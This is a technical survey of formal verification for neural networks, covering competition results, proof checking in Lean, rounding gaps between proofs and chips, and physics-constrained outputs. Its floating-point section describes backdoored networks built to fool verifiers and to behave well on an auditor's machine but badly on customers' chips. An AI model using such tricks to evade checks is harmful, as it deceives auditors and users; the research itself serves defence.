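VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on hardware of equal cost and with a time limit for each question. α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). It won again in 2026 against twelve others, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others.

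The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, came third with 79%.

The 94% flatters the field a little, because almost a third of the questions concern tiny networks that classify sentences. Without them the winner's share is 91%. The results for individual groups of networks vary more:

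| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

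Verification tools have made a lot of progress on ACAS Xu. In 2026, three tools settled every question, with a limit of 116 seconds each, though they ran on much faster hardware than Reluplex did.

The largest network, VGG-16, was easier to verify than transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of neurons that the input set leaves undecided matters more, and some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change. The organisers of the transformer test also removed questions that a simple linear bound could prove and questions where an attack quickly found a counterexample.

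Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to verify because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input and then applies softmax. Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, use a simpler substitute for one standard component, and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be verified was that changing each colour value by at most one brightness step would not change the label.

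The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner did. This may be a real advance, but the test has few known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly declared a property true. Judges marked ten of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

Making networks provably robust also lowers their accuracy. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but without any proof of robustness. In another test, which used networks trained specifically to make proofs easier, one network labeled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the images were both labeled correctly and robust to changes of two brightness steps. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

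No tool proved any of the 45 properties tested on three networks that recognise traffic signs. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them and left the other nine unresolved.

### Wrong proofs and TorchLean

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the judges marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One new tool gave 955 such answers, most of them because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A wrong counterexample is easy to detect by running the network, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues therefore say that a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

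A verifier can also prove a property of a network that differs from the one in use. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, export it to an exchange format and give the exported file to the verifier. If the export changes how the network pads an image or which words attention can use, the proof applies only to the exported version.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean. The same definition is used to run the network, train it and prove things about it. The type of each table of numbers includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have mismatched dimensions. An outside verifier can still do the hard search and output its bounds as a certificate, which Lean checks step by step against the definition.

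Working in Lean gives weaker results and slower calculation. On 30 questions about handwritten digits, interval bounds in Lean proved none and linear bounds proved 6, while an outside tool reported 13. The outside tool's additional results count as TorchLean proofs only once Lean has checked their certificates. In one experiment on a network that controls a physical system, a refinement step took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic and 0.015 seconds in Python.

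Some of the trusted base is outside Lean. The GPU kernels are not verified, and the check on handwritten digits used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's proof checker cannot verify. More generally, most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results.

### Certificates from sampling

All the methods described so far are meant to produce a worst-case proof, which covers every input in the set. Randomized smoothing gives a statistical certificate instead, and it works for networks of any size because it only requires running them.

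The method changes the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the network many times, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that label has probability p, above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every input within a straight-line distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Moving the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noise by r/σ standard deviations. This can lower p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, which stays above one half until r reaches the stated distance.

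Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph all get the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the certified distance is about 0.6. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one brightness step moves the photograph by 0.22, which is well within that distance.

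The certificate covers every change within that distance. Its only uncertainty comes from the estimate of p, which an unlucky sample can make wrong at most once in 1,000 times at this confidence level. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and the smoothed classifier takes many runs per answer and may be less accurate.

Other sampling methods give weaker guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues describe a mode of the verifier NNV that uses conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to set limits that a new output will probably fall within. The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn at random in the same way as the sample, so it gives little protection against an attacker who looks for exceptions. SobolBox, another competitor, searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports a property as true if both are acceptable. Its developer calls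 these results "high-confidence but unsound", and in 2026 the judges marked two of its answers about image generators as wrong.

The same distinction matters for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers representing a text change slightly. GPT-2 is far larger than the competition's vision transformers. But the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. The evidence for that factor comes from sampling, which supports the certificates but doesn't make them worst-case proofs. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, none were wrong in 450 tests, but the share of certified cases at one perturbation size fell from 54% to 40%.

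### What people want from a language model

Even a strict proof of that GPT-2 property would be of limited use. The small changes it covers mostly correspond to no text, since real words are separate points in the space of numbers. Closeness in numbers works tolerably for photographs, but it is a poor substitute for closeness in meaning. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small edit that should often change the answer, while rewording a whole question is a large edit that should often leave the answer the same.

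The competition's sentence classifiers show how far researchers can get around this. One must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers made many variants of each such question, with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing, and used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the resulting points. Across this task and a similar one on medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

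A counterexample in the box may be harmless, because it need not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a phrasing that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

A language model's outputs are even harder to verify. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but each token that a language model chooses becomes part of its next input. A proof about one token therefore doesn't extend to a whole answer unless it covers every text the model might have written so far. Verifiers also can't check whether answers are true, helpful or harmless, because nobody has formally defined which answers are. Proving that a model is robust doesn't show that its answers are true, since a model that gives the same false answer to every variant of a question is still robust.

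Some narrower properties can be stated exactly. For example, when a language model is trained to predict the next word, its calculation at each position must not use the words that come later. A wrong attention mask can let the model use those words while the program still runs and produces plausible text. George and colleagues make the mask part of the network's definition, which lets them state this requirement in Lean for texts with any content.

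## Does a proof about a network hold on the chip that runs it?

Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "cat" stays at least 0.001 above the score for "dog" for every allowed version of a photograph. Like most verifiers, it treats the network as a calculation with exact real numbers. If rounding on the chip can shift the difference between the scores by up to 0.002, the difference may fall to −0.001 and the chip may output "dog", so the proof does not hold on the chip. With a proven margin of 0.003, the difference on the chip would still be at least 0.001, so the label could not change.

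The verifier usually rounds as well, because it calculates its bounds in floating-point numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN and six other well-known verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. α,β-CROWN's proofs in the verification competition are therefore about idealised networks that never round.

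### Verified networks that failed

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first systematic attempt to exploit this gap. Jia and Rinard trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked both with a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Then they took the allowed variation that came closest to changing the label and altered its pixels by tiny random amounts until rounding changed the label.

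The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, each pairing an image with one of five ways to calculate a convolution in PyTorch. It worked on 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 photographs when the GPU used Winograd's method, which is fast but rounds more. With the same network and weights, it worked on only six when the GPU used another method. Jia and Rinard add that even a verifier that allows for rounding can be wrong if the chip uses a different method or number format from the one the verifier models.

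In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network to exploit the fact that the order of addition can change a floating-point result. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0 from left to right, but 256 − 256 + 1 gives 1. They built a neuron that produces the same effect in 64-bit arithmetic with weights of 10¹⁷. The deployed network added the 1 last and got 1, which switched on a backdoor. The solver used by the verifier MIPVerify got 0, so it missed the backdoor.

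They added this switch to a digit classifier. Whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network's answer moved up by one digit, so a 3 became a 4. The test allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, which was enough to trigger the backdoor in every image. MIPVerify should have reported 100% of the images as vulnerable or wrongly labelled. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

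Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that changes every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size, so the two huge weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the switch. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. The changes did not affect the network's accuracy, but they stop only this attack.

Murray describes a 2025 attack by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity in which a network misbehaves when the machine running it adds numbers in a certain order or uses a certain precision. Such a network could behave well on an auditor's computer and badly on the chip that customers use. A verifier that examined the idealised network would miss the problem even if its own arithmetic were perfect.

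### How much rounding matters for an honest network

Those attackers chose either the inputs or the network to suit their purpose. To find out how often ordinary networks have the problem, Murray tested a certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. If the constant for the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores is 2, changing a photograph by a distance of 0.3 can reduce that difference by at most 0.6. A photograph with a difference of 0.9 therefore keeps its label.

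*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents this certifier. The developers proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny and, in the process, found errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and so never rounds, but the networks it certifies do round their calculations.

On three ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter. A search around ordinary test images, at the distances people normally certify (0.14 to 0.3), found none. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at distances of 0.0004 to 0.009.

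A malicious supplier can do much more damage. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the final layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the chip makes large rounding errors that the subtraction cannot remove. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

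The gap is therefore mostly theoretical for a network that comes from a trusted source and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. It matters more when the weights come from an untrusted source, or when the chip uses fewer bits, as accelerators usually do.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 gets the bounds 1000 and 1001, which contain the true sum of 1000.4. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, uses this method.

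For a proof to cover the chip, its limits must also allow for rounding in the network. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, adds an allowance to each product, and the allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray ran ERAN's 32-bit mode on five networks, and on four of them it certified at most 0.02% of the test images. Murray then made a more lenient version, which leaves out some of the rounding and so is not strictly sound. Even this version lost most of its proofs on three of the five networks.

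### A margin larger than the error

Murray's own method instead adds up the network's rounding error once, at the end. It certifies a photograph if

margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the distance. E₁ is a proven limit on the rounding error at the photograph itself, and E₂ is a limit that holds for every image within the distance. In the example above, the margin is 0.9 and L × ε is 0.6. If E₁ and E₂ are 0.1 each, the photograph passes. If they are 0.2 each, it fails, even though its label may be safe.

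The table gives the share of test images that the network labelled correctly and the tool certified. The "measured" column uses a 64-bit run of the network to tighten the limits. ERAN's figures cover a smaller set of changes to each image, so the comparison favours ERAN.

| Test set | Murray, exact | With worst-case rounding | With measured rounding | ERAN, exact | ERAN, lenient 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
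| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images contain many large numbers, which cause more rounding, and because its certified distance is small. The network for 62 classes of characters, which has the same architecture, loses less than one percentage point. On a physics task, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons also raised the share of inputs lost to rounding, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Language models have much wider layers, so worst-case limits would probably be of little use for them without better methods.

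Neither tool certified anything at 16 bits. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, which is too many for the standard error formula to give a limit when the unit roundoff is 2⁻¹¹. Accelerators should do better because they usually keep their sums in 32 bits, but Murray leaves this case to future work. The theory also assumes that every operation rounds to nearest, and NVIDIA's matrix units do not round this way. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq but did not check the Python program that applies it.

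Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the spare 0.00001 is enough to cover rounding error. A guessed margin can be far too small, since Murray's altered digit classifier had rounding errors about a million times larger than the original's.

### Networks that use only whole numbers

Whole numbers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding, so the order makes no difference provided that the sum never overflows. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit sum can hold more than 131,000 of them. But a cell that limits every intermediate sum to 127 gets 27 for 100 + 100 − 100 and 100 for 100 − 100 + 100. The proof therefore has to include the width of the sums.

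To get exact results from floating-point hardware, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and the neurons' outputs to multiples of fixed steps. For example, if every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the chip's error is always below 0.005, rounding the chip's output to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact result.

Converting a trained network to whole numbers changes its outputs, so a proof about the original may not hold for the converted network. One option is to verify the whole-number network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that for ordinary properties, such as one score staying above another, this problem is in NP, as it is with exact numbers. Properties that refer to individual bits can be harder to verify. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026)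 reports that exact methods for whole-number networks are sound and complete but scale poorly in practice.

Debbas and colleagues instead bound how far apart the two networks' outputs can be. If the original has a proven margin of 0.5 and the conversion moves each score by at most 0.2, the converted network keeps a margin of at least 0.1. They follow the possible values through both networks using zonotopes, shapes that represent how values depend on shared inputs, much as linear bounds do. After each layer, the whole-number network rounds its values and then clamps them to the allowed range. Bounding these two operations together gives tighter limits than bounding them separately.

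On the ACAS Xu networks, the more precise version of the method gave limits 70–85% narrower than an earlier tool's for the two smallest ranges of inputs, in 65–80% less time. The earlier tool was more precise for larger ranges. A simpler version of the method was nearly 300 times faster than the earlier tool on average. The whole-number language models in Sable and FlashProve are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but Sable and FlashProve prove what a model computed for a given input, rather than how it behaves over a set of inputs.

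### Fixing the order of operations

Eight floating-point numbers can be added two at a time in 135,135 ways, not counting swaps that cannot change the result. A proof about rounded arithmetic is therefore much simpler if the software always adds them the same way.

Fixing the order of additions slows the computation, as it did for the batch-invariant kernels. Yang and colleagues report that Intel's oneMKL library gives bit-identical results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Fixing the type of instructions can more than halve its speed. Another approach makes the order irrelevant. A 4,288-bit register can hold any dot product of 64-bit numbers exactly, so the chip rounds only once, but this method takes several times as much work.

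A fixed order makes the result repeatable, but a verifier still has to account for every rounding step. Some tools do this by translating the network into C and passing it to a program verifier. Murray notes that these tools solve few of the problems in a benchmark for them whose largest network has 170,000 parameters. Another tool, FMIPVerify, handles rounding with an integer-programming solver, but its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

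### Lazy arithmetic

A chip could also calculate only as many digits as each decision requires. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes starting with the most significant digits. To evaluate a ReLU, the chip first has to determine whether the input is positive. If the leading digits give 0.75 and the rest can change this by at most 0.25, the input cannot be negative, and the chip can put off calculating the rest. If the leading digits cancel, it calculates more digits.

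Ordinary addition starts with the least significant digit because each carry affects the next digit up. The proposal uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, so a later digit can correct an earlier one, as in the Pentium's division. The adder can then produce its most significant digit first, after reading only two digits from each input.

Kushner and colleagues counted how many 8-bit blocks of digits an image classifier needed for each of 8.92 million comparisons:

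| Part of the network | Average blocks | Most blocks | Needed more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 1.004 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Max pooling | 1.229 | 1,151 | 18.3% |
| Whole network | 1.095 | 1,151 | 7.7% |

The very long comparisons in max pooling were exact ties. Two equal numbers never differ in any digit, so the comparison cannot stop early.

If the hardware works, a proof about exact real numbers would apply to the chip without an allowance for rounding error. Only the software exists, and it has significant overhead. Kushner and colleagues are still building the systolic array and give no figures for its speed, size or power. They also plan to triplicate the most significant digits to protect them from flipped bits.

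### The whole chain

Guaranteeing a network's behaviour on a physical chip requires several proofs, each of which must establish what the next one assumes. For example, a proof that a kernel is correct for real numbers cannot support a claim about its 32-bit results.

| Link | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Property to idealised network | Verifier results, some checked in Lean | Mostly small networks |
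| Exact to rounded arithmetic | Murray's limits, or whole numbers | No such limits for real matrix units |
| Network to kernels or accelerator commands | Proofs for single operations | Whole networks |
| Kernels to machine code | Trust in NVIDIA's translator | Undocumented machine language |
| Commands to RTL | Instruction-by-instruction equivalence | Few accelerators have a formal model |
| RTL to logic gates | Equivalence checking | Reliance on the checking tool |
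| Gates to one particular chip | Tests and monitors | Outside the reach of proof |

Several projects have connected adjacent steps between the proof and the chip. TorchLean (George et al.) proves that its executable model of 32-bit arithmetic agrees with exact calculation followed by rounding, as long as nothing overflows. It explicitly assumes that the GPU matches this model, including its rounding mode and reduction order.

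*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* extends TorchLean to GPU kernels. Its tools translate a PyTorch program and a kernel written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, into Lean, and AI agents try to prove that both give the same 32-bit results. The project covers 30 basic problems. Its proofs assume that both programs calculate functions such as exp identically, which may not hold if one runs on an ordinary processor and the other on a GPU. The proofs also cover only the CUDA source, so the compiler must still be trusted.

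For accelerators with open models, *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* connects tensor programs to hardware commands, one operation at a time. At the lower, register-transfer level (RTL), Hickey's AI-built processor project had no general tool for importing ordinary RTL into Lean. *Rtl2lean* (2026) now provides one, in which a language model proposes the steps of each proof and Lean checks them.

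No published project appears to have connected all the proofs needed to carry a guarantee from a network to the chip that runs it, even for a small network. The easiest candidate is probably an integer version of an ACAS Xu network on an open accelerator such as Gemmini. The network has only 300 ReLUs, its arithmetic would need no allowance for rounding error, and an SMT solver has already checked Gemmini's multiply-and-add cell. Someone would still have to prove that the cells together execute matrix instructions correctly, and that the compiler translates the network into the right sequence of those instructions.

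## How do physical laws bound what a network can output?

Engineers often know equations that a network's output should satisfy. In a water system, for example, as much water must leave a junction as enters it. Engineers can penalise the network during training for breaking such a law, or they can build the law into its output. Only the second option guarantees that the output will obey the law once the network is in use.

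### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose 10 litres of water a second enter a junction and leave through two pipes, and a network predicts flows of 6 and 5. These add up to 11, which violates conservation of mass by 1 litre a second. A physics penalty adds a term such as 1² to the loss, and training adjusts the network to keep that term small on the training examples. The penalty applies only during training, so a new input can still produce flows that add up to 11. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2025) says that small violations can build up when a network predicts a system step by step.

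A hard constraint is a condition that the network's design guarantees every output will meet. For instance, a network with a final ReLU can never return a negative flow. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2023) surveys more elaborate designs, including networks that learn a formula for a system's energy and derive the motion from it. The predicted motion conserves the learned energy, so the basic design is a poor fit for machines that lose energy to friction.

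### Correcting an output to fit a linear law

Any set of linear laws can be written as Ay = b, where y lists the outputs and each row of A holds the coefficients of one law. For the junction, A is the row (1, 1) and b is 10. The task is to find the point y′ that satisfies the laws and is closest to the network's output y.

Moving y at right angles to every row of A leaves Ay unchanged, so it only adds distance. The shortest correction therefore moves along the rows, which means that y′ = y − Aᵀλ for some list of numbers λ. Substituting this into Ay′ = b gives AAᵀλ = Ay − b. Solving for λ gives

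y′ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

This is called a projection. The inverse of AAᵀ exists as long as no row of A is a linear combination of the others. For the junction, AAᵀ = 1² + 1² = 2 and Ay − b = 1, so the formula subtracts 1/2 from each flow and returns 5.5 and 4.5.

The corrected flows, 5.5 and 4.5, add up to 10, but both may be wrong. If the true flows are 7 and 3, the correction changed the errors from 1 and 2 to 1.5 each, so the first flow became less accurate. The sum of the squared errors still fell from 5 to 4.5. The correction can never increase this sum if the true flows satisfy the law, but the law doesn't limit how large the remaining error is. The corrected flows would still add up to 10 if the true flows were 0 and 10.

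Rounding also weakens the guarantee slightly. If three equal flows must add up to 10, each should be 3.333…, but the nearest bfloat16 number is 3.328125, so the three stored flows add up to about 9.984.

### HardNet and inequalities

Many physical limits are ranges, such as a minimum and maximum pressure, and they can change with the input. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend the projection to constraints of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u:

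y′ = y + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)].

The first ReLU measures how far a quantity is below its lower limit, and the second how far it is above its upper limit. If the two pipes must carry between 8 and 10 litres in total, flows of 6 and 5 again become 5.5 and 4.5. Flows of 3 and 4 become 3.5 and 4.5, minus nothing from the upper limit, 

which they don't reach, and flows of 5 and 4 stay as they are. If l and u are both equal to b, the formula reduces to the projection above.

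With several constraints, the correction never affects a constraint that the output already meets, though it may not be the shortest correction possible. The method requires at least one acceptable output for every input, and the rows of A must be independent, so A can't have more rows than the network has outputs. Min and Azizan also prove that a large enough network with the extra layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints as closely as desired, although training may not find that network.

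HardNet was compared with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty, and DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs in many small steps. One task was to learn a curve that avoids certain regions. Another was to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, where a lower score is better.

| Method | Curve: mean squared error | Curve: largest violation | Optimisation: score | Optimisation: largest violation of an equation |
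|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | −27.43 | 15.1 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | −13.13 | 0.4 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | −12.57 | 0.0 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | −14.10 | 0.0 |

On the curve, the penalty did worse than no penalty. The 50 training points came only from the middle of the range, so the penalty probably had little effect outside it. The plain network's optimisation score looks best only because it violated the constraints. A conventional solver reached −14.28 but took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7 milliseconds for HardNet. Training took 22 minutes for HardNet and 78 seconds with the penalty.

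In a third task, HardNet steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, using a model of the vehicle's motion to set limits on each command. It broke none of the limits, while the network trained with a penalty broke some.

### Laws of motion

Spotorno and colleagues apply projection to systems that change over time. A numerical solver calculates the part of the motion that engineers understand, and a network learns only the rest, such as friction. After each step, the program moves the predicted state to the nearest one that satisfies the known laws.

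For example, a weight on a rod one metre long must stay at a position (x, y) with x² + y² = 1. If the network predicts (0.66, 0.88), the rod would have to be 1.1 metres long. The nearest allowed position is (0.6, 0.8). Nonlinear laws generally have no exact projection formula, but the program can apply the linear formula to a straight-line approximation of the law. One step reduces the implied length to about 1.005 metres, and further steps bring it closer to 1.

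On a rotating rigid body, a network without the constraint had an average error of 0.024 and an average violation of 0.495. Adding a penalty for violations raised the error to 0.090 and barely reduced the violation. Projection lowered the error to 0.019, and its faster version usually kept violations near 10⁻⁷ across the benchmarks. In a separate test on real batteries, a network with 68 parameters and built-in electrochemistry predicted voltage better than one with about 10,000 parameters and no built-in physics.

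Projection also failed in some tests. On a predator-prey model, the more exact version returned "not a number". On a simple mass and spring, a network trained with a penalty predicted new data better than projection did. The most impressive result, on a robot arm, came from a test where the built-in equations already described the whole motion, so the network had nothing to learn. The experiments are therefore good evidence that projection enforces a law, but weaker evidence that it makes predictions more accurate.

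### From a broken equation to a wrong solution

A physics-informed neural network is trained to satisfy a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rates of change. For example, in suitable units, the equation −u″ = a describes how a stretched string with fixed ends sags under a load. Here u is the sag at a point on the string, u″ is its second derivative, and a is the load at that point. The network takes a position on the string and returns the sag there.

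If the network's curve is v, its residual r = −v″ − a measures how far v is from satisfying the equation −u″ = a at each point. Engineers can calculate r without knowing the true solution u. They want to know the error e = v − u. Subtracting −u″ = a from −v″ = a + r gives −e″ = r.

Suppose the residual is never larger than R in size, and the network is wrong by at most B at the two ends of a string of length L. Compare e with the parabola

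p(x) = R·x(L − x)/2 + B.

Since −p″ = R, the difference p − e satisfies −(p − e)″ = R − r, which is never negative. The graph of p − e therefore never bends upwards, so it cannot dip below the straight line between its ends. It is at least 0 at both ends, so it is at least 0 everywhere, and e never exceeds p. The same argument applies to −e. The parabola is highest in the middle, which gives

|error| ≤ (L²/8) × R + B.

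For a string of length 1 with R = 0.08 and B = 0.001, the network's predicted sag is off by at most 0.011 at any point along the string. The factor L²/8 is a stability constant, which limits how much error a given residual can cause, and it must be derived separately for other equations.

### Bounding the residual everywhere

The argument works only if R holds at every point, but training checks only a finite number of points. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons et al., 2026) gives a counterexample in which the correct answer is 0 everywhere, but the function is 0 only at the training points and rises to 1 between them. Adding more points doesn't help if the function can become steep enough to still reach 1 between them.

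Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found a similar failure in a published network that models how contaminants spread through groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 when they checked 10,000 random points, but 21.09 when they checked a million.

∂-CROWN proves a bound on the residual across the whole region. A network's derivatives are themselves layered calculations, so the method bounds them with straight lines, as verifiers do for the network's output. It combines these into a bound on the residual and splits the region where that bound is loosest. For the groundwater network, it proved that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34, close to the largest value found by sampling. The proof took about four weeks on a laptop. It did not bound the error in the solution, because bounding that error requires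 a stability constant.

Mukherjee and colleagues added that step for several equations. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) adds it for networks that take a whole function, such as the load along the string, and return the whole solution. The table compares some of the proven limits with the errors measured against a reference solution.

| Equation | Source | Proven limit on the error | Measured error |
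|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, hardest setting | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.0012 |
| Poisson, one dimension (the string) | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | Hsiang and colleagues | 18 | 0.0007 |

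The error bound for the Helmholtz equation, which describes vibrations, is about 26,000 times the measured error. Near resonance, a small push at the right frequency causes a large vibration, and the bound has to cover the case where the residual acts as such a push. Tightening the bound on the residual's size alone would not fix this, because that bound was already close to the residual's true maximum.

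*Learn and Verify* (2026) trains one network to stay below the true solution and another to stay above it, then uses interval arithmetic to prove that they do. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) uses a simple condition on the residual to bound the relative error for two kinds of equation used in control engineering.

Chaotic systems are much harder because small errors grow exponentially. Hsiang and colleagues ran a network for 25 steps on a chaotic equation, and its largest residual jumped from about 10 to about 100,000 around the tenth step. The proven residual showed that the network had failed, but there was no useful limit on the solution's error.

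Hsiang and colleagues also bounded the output of a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one set of starting conditions, they proved that its forecast temperature never exceeds 47.24 °C anywhere in a region covering California, including between grid points. The calculation took 3.6 hours on one GPU. The bound applies only to the forecast, so the real temperature could have been higher. They leave the effect of rounding on the chip to future work.

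### Worst cases in a power grid

Grid operators repeatedly calculate the cheapest way for power stations to meet demand without overloading any equipment. A neural network can estimate the answer much faster, but a bad estimate could overload a line. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) presents a way to calculate the largest violation of equipment limits that the network's estimates could cause anywhere in a range of demands.

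Suppose a power station can produce at most 80 megawatts, and a small network sets its output to

70 + 0.5 × ReLU(demand − 75),

for demands between 60 and 100 megawatts. Tests at 60, 70, 80 and 90 megawatts find no violation. An exact solver considers both cases of the ReLU. In the inactive case the output is 70, and in the active case it rises to 82.5 at a demand of 100. The worst violation is therefore 2.5 megawatts. For a real network, the solver gives every ReLU a yes-or-no variable for its two cases and searches for the demands that cause the largest violation. If it finishes, no demand in the range can cause a larger one.

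Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, combined this calculation with a physics penalty, which measured how far the network's answer was from satisfying the conditions for the cheapest safe plan. They used a simplified, linear model of three grids with 39, 118 and 162 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Each customer's demand could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Networks trained with the penalty had smaller worst-case violations than ordinary networks, but the penalty weight that is best for the average error may not be best for the worst case.

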